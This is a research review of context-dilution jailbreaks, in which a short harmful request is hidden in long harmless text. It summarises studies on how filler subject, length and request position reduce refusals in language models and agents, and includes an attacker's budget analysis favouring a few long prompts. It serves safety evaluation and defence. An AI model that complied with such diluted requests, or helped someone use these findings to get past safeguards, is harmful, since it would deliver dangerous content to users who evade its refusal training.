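# Jailbreaks that hide a short harmful request in long harmless text

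## What is a context-dilution jailbreak?

A context-dilution jailbreak is a prompt that hides a short harmful request in much longer harmless text, so that a language model fails to refuse it. The model would usually refuse the same request if it were sent alone. The user states the request in plain words and surrounds it with ordinary text, such as an article or a series of unrelated questions. A more precise definition requires some background on how models read long inputs and how developers train them to refuse.

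### Tokens, the context window and attention

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens are about 75 English words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The context window is the number of tokens a model can work with at once. This limit covers the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents the user has attached, and the answer the model is writing.

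Over the course of 2023, context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million, according to *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil, Durmus and colleagues. The main Claude models of late 2026 take a million tokens, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*. That is roughly 750,000 words by OpenAI's rule of thumb. Anthropic compares the window to working memory and warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. The warning concerns ordinary work such as finding a fact in a long document, but a model can lose track of a harmful request in a long document in the same way.

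A model writes its answer one token at a time, using attention to draw on earlier tokens at each step. It gives every earlier token a weight, with larger weights for tokens more relevant to the current step, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights add up to one, so giving more weight to one passage leaves less for the rest. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights over the input. The attention share of a part of the input is the fraction of a head's total weight that falls on it.

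### Refusal training, jailbreaks and guardrails

Pretraining on large amounts of text teaches a model to continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In the simplest version, they mix ordinary prompts paired with helpful answers and harmful prompts paired with refusals, then train the model to imitate the responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples, which was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Too much refusal training causes over-refusal, where the model starts declining harmless requests.

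Developers can also teach refusal in several other ways. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three of them on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: imitation of refusals, imitation of refusals with written reasoning, and training on preferences between answers. The internal computation behind a refusal differed with the method. No method produced a model with all three of these properties: its refusals did not depend on a few fragile components, its general ability stayed intact, and developers could correct its safety behaviour with small edits. OpenAI has partly moved away from refusal training. It used refusal training for o3, but for GPT-5 Thinking it used safe-completion training, which focuses on whether the answer is safe (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025).

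A jailbreak is an attempt to get past such training. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines it as an attack in which the system's user tries to get around restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusals.

Many services also run a guardrail, a separate classifier that labels the model's input or output as safe or unsafe. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, described such filtering as the most widely used defence in production. The usual measure of a guardrail is its unsafe recall, the percentage of unsafe items it labels unsafe. A guardrail helps most when it and the model fail on different prompts, but NIST cautions that their failures may be correlated. Long harmless text may be a shared weakness, since the guardrail has to read the same long prompt.

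### The structure of the prompt and the harmful share

In a context-dilution prompt, the harmful span is the words that state the harmful request, and the filler is all the other text, whether or not it relates to the request. The filler can come before the harmful span, after it, or both.

The harmful share measures how diluted the request is:

harmful share = length of the harmful span ÷ length of the whole input

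If a 20-word request that the model should refuse appears in a 200-word prompt, the harmful share of the prompt is 10%. In a 20,000-word prompt, it is 0.1%. Those 20,000 words are about 27,000 tokens, less than 3% of a million-token window. If the user filled the whole window, the share would drop to about 0.003%. The request is just as long and explicit in all of these prompts, and a person who found it would easily recognise it. The share is about the same in words or tokens, provided that both lengths are in the same unit. *LongGuard* (2026) also applies this ratio to guardrails.

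Two prompts with the same harmful share can have different effects, because the share doesn't capture where the request appears or what the filler is about. Adding filler to lower the share also lengthens the prompt. If the model then refuses less often, the cause could be the smaller share, or the model could be handling any very long input badly. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to hold either the share or the length fixed.

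### What counts as success

To test a jailbreak, researchers take a set of requests that the model should refuse, build a prompt around each one, and score the answers. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, contains 400 harmful behaviours that are text only and 110 that involve images. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an older set, AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions.

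Two figures then summarise the answers. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfils, as scored by a judge, usually another model that compares each answer with the original request and returns a yes or a no. The non-refusal rate is the percentage of harmful requests that the model does not decline, whether or not its answer is usable. It takes little compute, because a short program can check whether each answer opens with a stock refusal phrase.

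The two can be far apart. To give a harmful answer, a model has to be willing to help and also capable of it, as Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, point out. One of their cases is an earlier report of 43% success against GPT-4 from nothing more than translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When they tried to reproduce it, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They found that this is a general tendency: jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less competent. Their own scoring rule takes both conditions into account:

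score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings between 0 and 1. An answer scores zero if it refuses, or if it complies but contains nothing of substance.

Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to prompts that used 17 jailbreak methods. The answers came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Dolphin, a model without safety training. Scoring the answers by matching refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the resulting ranking of the methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. The HarmBench classifier overstated harmfulness by only 0.01, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the human one. A non-refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that one jailbreak works better than another.

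In long prompts, the non-refusal rate can also exceed the attack success rate because the model may miss the request. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates for its attack with long harmless text. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, placing the request around a quarter to halfway through the text gave the highest non-refusal rate and the lowest attack success rate, and the paper suggests that the model had failed to locate the request. Mistral-7B-v0.3 refused less and less as the text grew, but its attack success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%. A model that overlooks a request neither refuses nor fulfils it, so reporting only non-refusals for a context-dilution jailbreak mixes safety failures with cases where the model missed the request. Safe-completion training makes the problem worse, because models trained this way can respond to a harmful request without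 either refusing it or helping an attacker.

Attack success rates have their own weakness, since they depend on the judge. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six common judges on the same two datasets of human-labelled answers. One dataset contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight kinds of jailbreak, none of them refusals. The non-refusal rate therefore counts all 330 as successes, but human labellers counted only 73, or 22%. On that dataset, the judge from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, had a precision of 64.7%, so about a third of the answers it marked as successful were failures according to the human labels. The best judge, JADES, which splits each request into sub-questions and scores them separately, agreed with the labels 95.2% of the time.

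Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model was allowed to generate could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30% under the phrase-matching metrics of earlier work. Success rates are therefore hard to compare across papers, and comparisons with and without the filler within a single experiment are more reliable.

### How it differs from similar attacks

People most easily confuse context dilution with many-shot jailbreaking, which also relies on very long prompts. A many-shot prompt contains hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the attacker's real question. The model picks up the pattern and continues it. Anil and colleagues found that the attack's effectiveness grew with the number of exchanges according to a power law, as it also did when models learned harmless tasks from examples in the prompt. Nearly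 all of a many-shot prompt is harmful text, and lengthening it adds more, whereas lengthening a context-dilution prompt adds only harmless text around the same short request. An input filter therefore has hundreds of harmful passages to catch in a many-shot prompt but only one in a context-dilution prompt.

A context-dilution jailbreak differs from prompt injection mainly in who writes the instruction. In the jailbreak, it is the user, who wants the harmful answer. In indirect prompt injection, as NIST describes it, a third party plants an instruction in a web page, document or other resource that the model will later read, and the user is often the one harmed. The planted instruction may be a short span in a long harmless document, so the two attacks can have the same layout. An injected instruction also doesn't have to ask for anything that refusal training covers. It might only tell the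 model to stop using its search tool. Some authors use "prompt injection" more loosely, for any insertion of a request into other text, including text the user supplies.

A third family of attacks changes the request itself. NIST lists encodings, ciphers, synonyms, words broken into pieces, and translation into less common languages. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) groups such methods as "prompt rewriting". When these methods work, it is because the model can still understand the request even though its form is unlike anything in its safety training. A pure context-dilution jailbreak leaves the wording of the request unchanged, so the harmful span would be just as recognisable on its own. An attacker can combine the two, in which case a high success rate does not show how much the filler contributed.

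### Precursors in 2024

The survey by Yi and colleagues sorts attacks that need no access to a model's internals into three families: filling in templates, rewriting prompts, and having another model write the prompts. It has no separate family for attacks that hide a request in long harmless text. The attacks that led to this method appeared in the same year as the survey.

Many-shot jailbreaking showed that the new, larger context windows were a security problem. Anil and colleagues got no harmful responses from Claude 2.0 with 5 example dialogues, but got them consistently with 256. On one set of harmful requests, they tested prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the effect did not level off. The usual kinds of additional training raised the number of examples an attacker needed, but did not stop the attack at every length. These results did not show whether length would make a model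 less safe without the harmful examples.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hide Your Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives*, used no harmful examples. They put a request inside a harmless "carrier article" on a related subject and argued that the article would draw attention away from the request, because attention weights have a fixed total. On 100 test requests, they reported success rates of 76% for Vicuna-13B, 49% for Llama-2-7B, 78% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for GPT-4. They also described a trade-off that recurred in later measurements. A longer or less relevant article makes a refusal less likely, but it also makes the model more likely to discuss the article and ignore the request. Their best results came from articles of around 12 sentences. If each sentence has 20 words, a 20-word request makes up about 8% of the text, which is mild dilution compared with what today's context windows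 allow.

In *SequentialBreak*, Saiem, Shanto and colleagues (2024) used a different kind of filler, placing one harmful item among a series of harmless ones in a single prompt. They tested three settings (a list of questions, a dialogue to complete and a game with levels) on six models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, and reported high success rates throughout. They also explained the results by attention, which they thought gave the harmful item too little priority among the others. The experiment isolates the effect of dilution less well than the carrier articles do, because in two of the three settings they also reworded the request to fit its surroundings, and the fictional framing may have contributed to the success. Their prompts also contained only a handful of items. Shah and colleagues (2025) later tested harmless filler thousands of tokens long.

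## Does long harmless text really make models comply?

Harmless filler roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers from some small models from 2024. In later tests, most of the larger and newer models still refused a plainly stated request inside much longer text. However, the two sets of tests differ in so many other ways that the size and age of the models can't explain the whole gap.

### The haystack experiment

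Shah and colleagues took 80 harmful requests from HarmBench and put each one in front of a long harmless passage on the same subject. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the passages, which were not allowed to contain the answer. They estimate that a HarmBench prompt is about 100 tokens long, or about 0.5% of the 20,000-token prompts they used to compare positions.

They compared this attack with many-shot jailbreaking and with PAIR, a method in which an attacking model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's answers. The table gives the attack success rates of all three, as scored by the HarmBench classifier.

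| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request alone | 23.7% | 23.7% | 58% | 23% |
| Request with long harmless filler | 58.8% | 42.5% | 54.5% | 28.8% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 45.0% | 22.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| PAIR | 22.0% | 34.6% | 41.3% | 15.3% |

With Llama, the filler raised the number of successful requests from about 19 of the 80 to 47, and with Qwen from about 19 to 34. These are large effects for text that contains nothing harmful. With Gemini, the number rose by about five. In a single run over 80 requests, a rate of 23% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the Gemini result is weak evidence of any effect.

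Mistral's drop of 3.5 points could also be chance. But its refusals became rarer as the filler grew, and the gap between non-refusals and successes widened. Shah and colleagues infer from this gap that the long text damaged both the model's tendency to refuse and its ability to carry out the task. A more direct check would be to put harmless tasks of similar difficulty in the same filler and see how often Mistral completed them.

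*TrustLDM* (2026), a benchmark for diffusion language models, found a similar pattern. These models refine many words of an answer at once instead of writing it strictly from left to right. Two of them, LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, gave more harmful answers when the text added after the request was short than when it was long. When it was long, they sometimes discussed the added text and didn't answer the request. *TrustLDM* attributes this to the two models being relatively poor at following instructions.

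If a model is safe only because it loses track of the task, a more able model will not have that protection. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance Claude models lost on five benchmarks under 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. Performance fell more on reasoning-heavy tasks than on tasks that mainly need recall. These figures cover jailbreaks in general and don't measure how much long filler in particular would degrade a strong model, but they make it unwise to expect the Mistral pattern from strong models.

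### Comparison with other attacks

The filler beat both established attacks on the three open models, but many-shot jailbreaking beat it on Gemini. The result on the open models is less impressive than it looks, because in five of the eight pairings of an established attack with a model, the attack did worse than sending the request alone. On Mistral, all three attacks, including the filler, did worse than the plain request. PAIR was also at a disadvantage because each target model served as its own attacker, so in three of the four cases a model with seven or eight billion parameters rewrote the request. Comparing the filler with the plain request is therefore a better way to judge its effect.

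Shah and colleagues also claim that an attacker with a fixed amount of computing does better with a few long prompts than with many short ones. They count only the tokens that the target model reads. If the budget is *B* tokens, the request takes 100 and the filler takes *L*, the attacker can make

N = B ÷ (100 + L)

attempts. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds for a given request, the chance that at least one of the *N* attempts succeeds is

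1 − (1 − p)^N

The researchers estimated *p* for each request from 100 runs and averaged the final result over all requests. Some filler was better than none at every budget they tried. The best filler length was about 1,000 tokens for a budget of 10,000, and about 10,000 tokens for a budget of 50,000, where the attacker makes about five attempts instead of 500.

Five attempts with filler can beat 500 short ones because repetition only helps with requests that the model sometimes answers. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will almost certainly get through in 500 attempts. Filler is useful if it makes the model sometimes answer requests that it would otherwise never answer. The claim is less secure for large budgets, though, because a request that failed in all 100 runs gets a *p* of zero, even if it would have succeeded once in 300 attempts. This understates what 500 short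 attempts can do. The calculation also leaves out the work of writing the filler, which an attacker does only once, and the length of the answers, which would count against the many short attempts.

### Fifteen newer models

All four models in the haystack experiment are small or fast models of an earlier generation. Shah and colleagues say that in initial experiments a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the task was embedded in a long record of earlier steps. They give no rates for o3.

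Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) report a much larger set of results in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. They tested 15 models on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, with no filler, with 16,000 tokens of unrelated text from old books, and with 64,000 tokens of it. They mainly studied harmful goals that a model has to infer, but in a control condition the request appeared word for word at a random place in the text. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question. The control condition is close to a pure context-dilution jailbreak, and an extreme one, since a 20-token request makes up about 0.03% of a 64,000-token prompt.

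The measure is the percentage of answers that do not fulfil the harmful request, or 100 minus the attack success rate. In the control condition, the average across the 15 models was 100% with no filler, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking stayed at 100%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 91% at the longest length, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell to 92%.

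Gemini 3 Flash was the exception. It was safe in 72% of cases at 16,000 tokens and only 55% at 64,000, and it accounts for more than half of the average loss at that length. The other 14 models averaged about 97%. In the public leaderboard scores that Fu and colleagues list for all 15 models, Gemini 3 Flash ranked second for mathematics and third for long queries, so being good at long prompts evidently does not guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests in them. Gemini 3 Pro, from the same family, was safe in 96% of cases.

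The scoring rule makes the models look somewhat safer than they are. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. Answers therefore counted as safe if they contained prohibited material but didn't directly fulfill the request, or if the model had overlooked the request. Fu and colleagues also ran a version with harmless items, which shows how often models might overlook a request. GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, handled a plainly stated harmless item correctly 95% of the time with no filler and 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens. At that length, 99% of its answers in the harmful version counted as safe. Some of those answers may be safe only because the model overlooked the request, but not all of them can be, because a model that found about three-quarters of the requests and fulfilled 1% must have held back on most of the ones it found.

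Two further checks support the main result. On all 520 AdvBench requests, GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 averaged 97.4% at 64,000 tokens. On 100 requests from HarmBench, the source that Shah and colleagues used, GPT-oss-20b fell from 98% with no filler to 92% at 64,000 tokens, and GPT-oss-120b fell from 97% to 91%. Filler had a slightly larger effect on the HarmBench requests, but the effect was far smaller than the 35-point change in Llama-3.1-8B.

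### When the model has to infer the goal

Fu and colleagues found that models were much less safe when the text never stated the harmful goal and the model had to infer it. At 64,000 tokens, average safety was between 40% and 45%, depending on the kind of inference. Most of this failure isn't due to dilution. Across the three kinds of inference, safety averaged only 55% with no filler, and 64,000 tokens of filler lowered it to 42%.

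The average hides large differences between models. On the full set of 520 requests, GPT-oss-120b fell from 91.1% with no filler to 46.3% at 64,000 tokens, so the added length accounted for most of that model's failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from about 8% to about 22%. Fu and colleagues did not run their harmless version on that model, so it is unclear whether the rise is another case of lost ability. GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash, which were tested on the harmless version, all worked out the goals at least 95% of the time, even in the longest prompts. Those three models could therefore understand what the text implied, but they often failed to treat it as something to refuse.

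More reasoning before the answer helped. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b was safe in 12% of cases at its low reasoning setting, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Fu and colleagues read the reasoning of GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. The model put the goal together without recognising it as harmful in 72.7% of cases at the low setting, compared with 13.0% at the high setting. This is a correlation, as they point out, and the extra reasoning could also help in other ways.

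Additional safety training made one small reasoning model safer, but also made it refuse many more harmless prompts. The model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was outside the main group of 15 and was safe in only 72% of cases even when the request was explicit. Two published training methods, SafePATH and STAR-1, each raised that to 100%. When the model had to infer the goal, safety rose from 34.2% to 82.3% with SafePATH and to 55.0% with STAR-1. On a separate set of harmless prompts, refusals rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and to 36.4% with STAR-1.

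### The LongSafety benchmark

Tests with realistic documents gave much worse results. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compiled 1,543 cases, each pairing a short instruction with web text averaging 5,424 words. Crowd workers searched for documents about sensitive subjects and wrote instructions that might draw an unsafe answer. The researchers kept the instruction most likely to do so for each document. The cases cover seven kinds of harm, from illegal activity to biased opinions, and six kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions.

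All 16 models tested were less safe with the document than without it, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed above 55% safe with it. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the two conditions were tested differently. In the short version, the model was given only the instruction and answered once. In the long version, it answered twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and the case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. A model that answered safely 80% of the time regardless of the document, with independent failures, would score 80% on the short version and 64% on the long one.

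We can put a limit on how much this rule matters. A model's average safety across the two orders would be highest if every failed case failed in only one of them, which would put the average halfway between its long score and 100%. The last column of the table gives this highest possible average for eight of the models, calculated from the scores that Lu and colleagues report.

| Model | Instruction alone | With document, both orders safe | Upper limit on average of the two orders |
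| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 88.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2% | 37.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.6% | 19.1% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74.2% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 39.6% | 12.3% | 56.2% |

For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, even the upper limit is about 17 points below the score without a document, so these models do become less safe, probably by much more than that. For GPT-4o mini, Mistral-7B and four of the eight models not listed here, the stricter rule could account for the whole drop if the failures divide in an unlikely way. This is consistent with the published scores.

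A smaller experiment in the same paper separates the effect of length from the effect of having a document at all. Lu and colleagues took 200 of the longest cases and cut the documents to various lengths, keeping the most relevant paragraphs first. The two Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew, as expected if dilution were the cause. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. For those two, having text about the harmful subject seems to have mattered more than the instruction's share of the prompt.

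### Why the tests disagree

Both of the larger studies included GPT-4o mini. Fu and colleagues found it safe in 97% of cases with 64,000 tokens of old books around the request, while Lu and colleagues found it safe in 37.1% with a few thousand words of related web text. It did far worse with far less text, so the results must depend heavily on something other than the model and the share of the text that is harmful.

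The choice of requests is one likely cause. Before any filler was added, Fu and colleagues' models were safe on 100% of requests, while GPT-4o mini was safe on only 64.2% of the *LongSafety* instructions. AdvBench requests are blatant, and developers have had them since 2023. Many *LongSafety* instructions ask for something milder, such as a one-sided article, which a model may not have learned to refuse. Filler probably changes a model's response more easily when the model is already unsure whether to refuse. In the haystack experiment, too, the plain request succeeded at least 23% of the time.

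The studies also used different filler. Shah and colleagues used text on the same subject as the request, as did Lu and colleagues, and both groups found that it did more harm than unrelated text. Fu and colleagues used unrelated books. They also placed the request at random, while Shah and colleagues put it at the start, where it worked best for the attacker.

The haystack experiment also made the harmful request itself the model's instruction, whereas in the control condition of Fu and colleagues, the request was a passage somewhere in a book and the instruction was a neutral question at the end. A model could respond to that question in several ways without doing what the passage asked, and the judge would count all of them as safe. Fu and colleagues also used a stricter threshold for counting an answer as harmful. They required the top score on a five-point scale, while *LongSafety* counted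 any answer that its judge labelled unsafe.

These differences all tend to make Fu and colleagues' results look safer than the other two sets, but the choice of model still matters. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had two of the three largest drops in *LongSafety* and the two largest increases in attack success in the haystack experiment, so they were vulnerable in two quite different tests. Mistral-7B's refusal rate had less room to fall because it already refused less often without long text. Its *LongSafety* score on instructions alone was the lowest of all 16 models, which is consistent with its 58% attack success rate on plain requests.

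Running the haystack prompts on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, or Fu and colleagues' control condition on Llama-3.1-8B, would settle the matter. Until someone does this, the newer models' high scores are good evidence that unrelated filler rarely makes them comply with a blatant request. They are weaker evidence about related filler with the request at the front.

### Agents and current models

Tests of agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, give another reason for caution about refusal rates. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract,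 although the results section describes a fall of only about half. GPT-5 refused at a very high rate at every length tested.

Neither shift is strong evidence about safety by itself. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but its performance on harmless tasks also fell to zero. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to the pattern that would worry a developer. It kept most of its ability, and with up to 50,000 tokens of padding it refused slightly less and did slightly better on the harmful tasks.

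Safety instructions can also lose their effect in long prompts, though in *LongSafety* one set of instructions raised GPT-4o's score from 40.4% to 95.2% at an average length of about 5,400 words. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested safety instructions with increasing amounts of padding, on requests that already used one of four other jailbreaks. The instructions were competitive with the paper's other defences in short prompts, but with long padding the model did worse with the instructions than without them.

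The documents that developers publish with their newest models don't show whether long harmless text makes models comply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". Its jailbreak section covers a fixed set of adversarial prompts written by attacking models, and attackers that adapt over several turns, but does not report how refusal changes with the amount of harmless text. Anthropic's September 2026 summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise refers to single-turn and multi-turn harmful requests. The model gave undesirable answers to the single-turn requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

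The most recent public results on named models for explicit requests in harmless text therefore seem to be those for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and others of about the same age. These results stop at 64,000 tokens, about 6% of a million-token context window.

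## Does it matter what the filler is and where the request stands?

The filler's subject and the request's position both matter, though how much depends on the model. A plain request usually gets through more often in filler on the same subject than in unrelated filler, and more often at the start of a long prompt than at the end. On some models the success rate rises, falls and then rises again as the prompt grows, so more filler is not always worse for safety.

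### Harmful, harmless and meaningless filler

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the filler in many-shot jailbreaking prompts. They built prompts of up to 128,000 tokens from harmful dialogues, harmless dialogues, essays or "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin used as placeholder text, and always put the request last. They used 50 requests, and left out any that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o answered when asked plainly.

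If many-shot jailbreaking worked only by showing the model a pattern of harmful answers, harmless filler should have had little effect. For three of the models, the table shows the highest attack success rate with each kind of filler at any length below 128,000 tokens, then the rate at the full 128,000. With no filler, the rates were about 2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 3% for Llama-3.1-70B and 10% for Qwen2.5-7B.

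| Filler | Llama-3.1-8B: highest / full length | Llama-3.1-70B: highest / full length | Qwen2.5-7B: highest / full length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful dialogues | 10% / 0% | 49% / 85% | 21% / 87% |
| Harmless dialogues | 22% / 2% | 90% / 33% | 19% / 71% |
| Essays | 44% / 0% | 91% / 15% | 14% / 68% |
| Mock Latin | 42% / 5% | 56% / 95% | 14% / 18% |

At the shorter lengths, every kind of harmless filler worked better than harmful dialogues on both Llama models. A single harmless exchange of about 250 tokens raised the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 83%, while a single harmful exchange raised it to 47%.

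Kim and colleagues write that harmless dialogues worked better than harmful ones on the Llama models at all lengths, but their detailed figures contradict this for the longest prompts. At 128,000 tokens, harmful dialogues succeeded 85% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B and harmless ones only 33%. Harmful dialogues also succeeded more often on Qwen2.5-7B at that length. So harmful content can help an attacker in very long prompts, although mock Latin, which has no harmful content, succeeded 95% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B.

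A large caveat to all of these comparisons is that every prompt opened with an adversarial instruction telling the model to play a role without restrictions. Without filler, this instruction rarely worked on the Llama models in the table (2% and 3%), but the high rates came from the instruction and the filler together. Kim and colleagues tried a neutral instruction only with harmful dialogues, so their results don't show what harmless filler would have done alone.

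Their success rate is also looser than the HarmBench one. The judge, GPT-4o, was told to look mainly at whether the model accepted or rejected the request, so the figure is close to a non-refusal rate. With 50 requests, a rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The gap between essays and mock Latin on Llama-3.1-8B could therefore be chance, but the gap between essays and harmful dialogues is too large to be.

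### Related and unrelated text

Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that random HTML, the code of web pages, had much less effect than their related passages. Their explanation is that the model attends to related text, leaving less attention for the request, but largely ignores unrelated text. This doesn't fully account for the other experiment, where mock Latin should then have had little effect but worked about as well as essays, which were also unrelated to the requests.

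Both groups saw these effects on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. The adversarial instruction is a more likely cause. A model with safety training may easily recognise a jailbreak instruction followed at once by a harmful request. Any text between the two would break up that pattern, almost regardless of its subject. If so, the filler in the experiment by Kim and colleagues partly hid the attacker's instruction, whereas the filler used by Shah and colleagues could hide only the request. Rerunning the harmless fillers with a neutral instruction would test this.

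Another possibility is that HTML is a special case, since it consists largely of tags that a model may treat differently from prose. Lu and colleagues compared kinds of filler by testing each of 400 *LongSafety* instructions alone, with randomly chosen words, with an unrelated document and with its own related document. The three fillers were equally long. Two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models were all least safe with the related document. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects, so it mattered little whether unrelated filler made sense.

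The kind of filler made less difference to the Llama models than to the GPT-4o models. This fits poorly with Shah and colleagues' finding that relevance had a large effect on a Llama model. The mismatch is more surprising because a *LongSafety* document can contain material for an unsafe answer, which should make related text more dangerous, whereas Shah and colleagues kept such material out of their filler.

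This may be because random words had already removed most of the Llama models' safety, so a related document could not lower it much further. On the full benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B was among the least safe models with the related document. HarmBench requests are more blatant, so the model may still refuse many of them in unrelated text, and related text could then reduce its safety more.

### The position of the request

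Shah and colleagues placed the request at different positions in 20,000 tokens of related filler. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate and the non-refusal rate fell steadily as the request moved from the start to the end. Qwen2.5-7B was also most vulnerable with the request at the start, and it refused more often when the request came at the end. The attack succeeded less often in between, where the model seems to have missed the request.

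This dip probably depends on the filler as well as the model. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compared how well models did on harmless problems placed in the middle and at the end of a long prompt. With 8,000 tokens of neutral filler, the difference was at most four percentage points for each of the first five models tested. At 64,000 tokens, the one Qwen model among them did 30 points worse in the middle than at the end, while the difference for three of the others was still at most four points.

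Filler made of other questions was far more disruptive. At 64,000 tokens, accuracy on questions placed in the middle fell by between 22 points (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 94 points (MiMo-v2-Flash). About 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the filler questions, compared with 22% at the end, where small whole-number answers often matched by chance. So the models were often answering the wrong question. A harmful request in the middle of a long prompt may fail for the same reason, but this confusion wouldn't protect a model that doesn't mix up the questions.

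Shah and colleagues also tested the goal's position in a browser agent built on GPT-4o. They used BrowserART, a set of harmful web tasks partly adapted from HarmBench, and moved only the goal. Again, the agent carried out more harmful tasks with the goal at the start of its prompt than at the end, both for plain requests and for three kinds of adversarial wording. The text between the goal and the answer was the agent's ordinary working material (a description of the web page, a list of possible actions and a record of earlier steps), so an attacker doesn't have to write filler for this kind of agent.

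Shah and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the effect of position. In one passage, they attribute the success of early requests to greater attention from the model, and suggest that models give late instructions a lower priority. In another, they suggest that models weight nearby text more heavily as they write, so a request at the start receives less safety attention than one just before the answer.

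The refusal rates favour the second account. A model that gave late requests a low priority would often miss them, and its non-refusal rate would be high, as Qwen2.5-7B's was for requests in the middle. But both models refused more when the request came last, so they had evidently detected it. The second account has a gap too, since it doesn't explain why the model pays enough attention to an early request to carry it out but not enough to refuse it. Acting on a request may take less attention than recognising it as harmful, but researchers would have to measure the attention itself to establish that, because success rates alone can't.

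There is little other evidence on position. *LongSafety* tested every instruction both before and after its document, but one can't tell from its combined score which order was worse. Fu and colleagues found little sign that models overlooked the middle of the text, but that experiment moved fragments of an unstated goal rather than a complete request.

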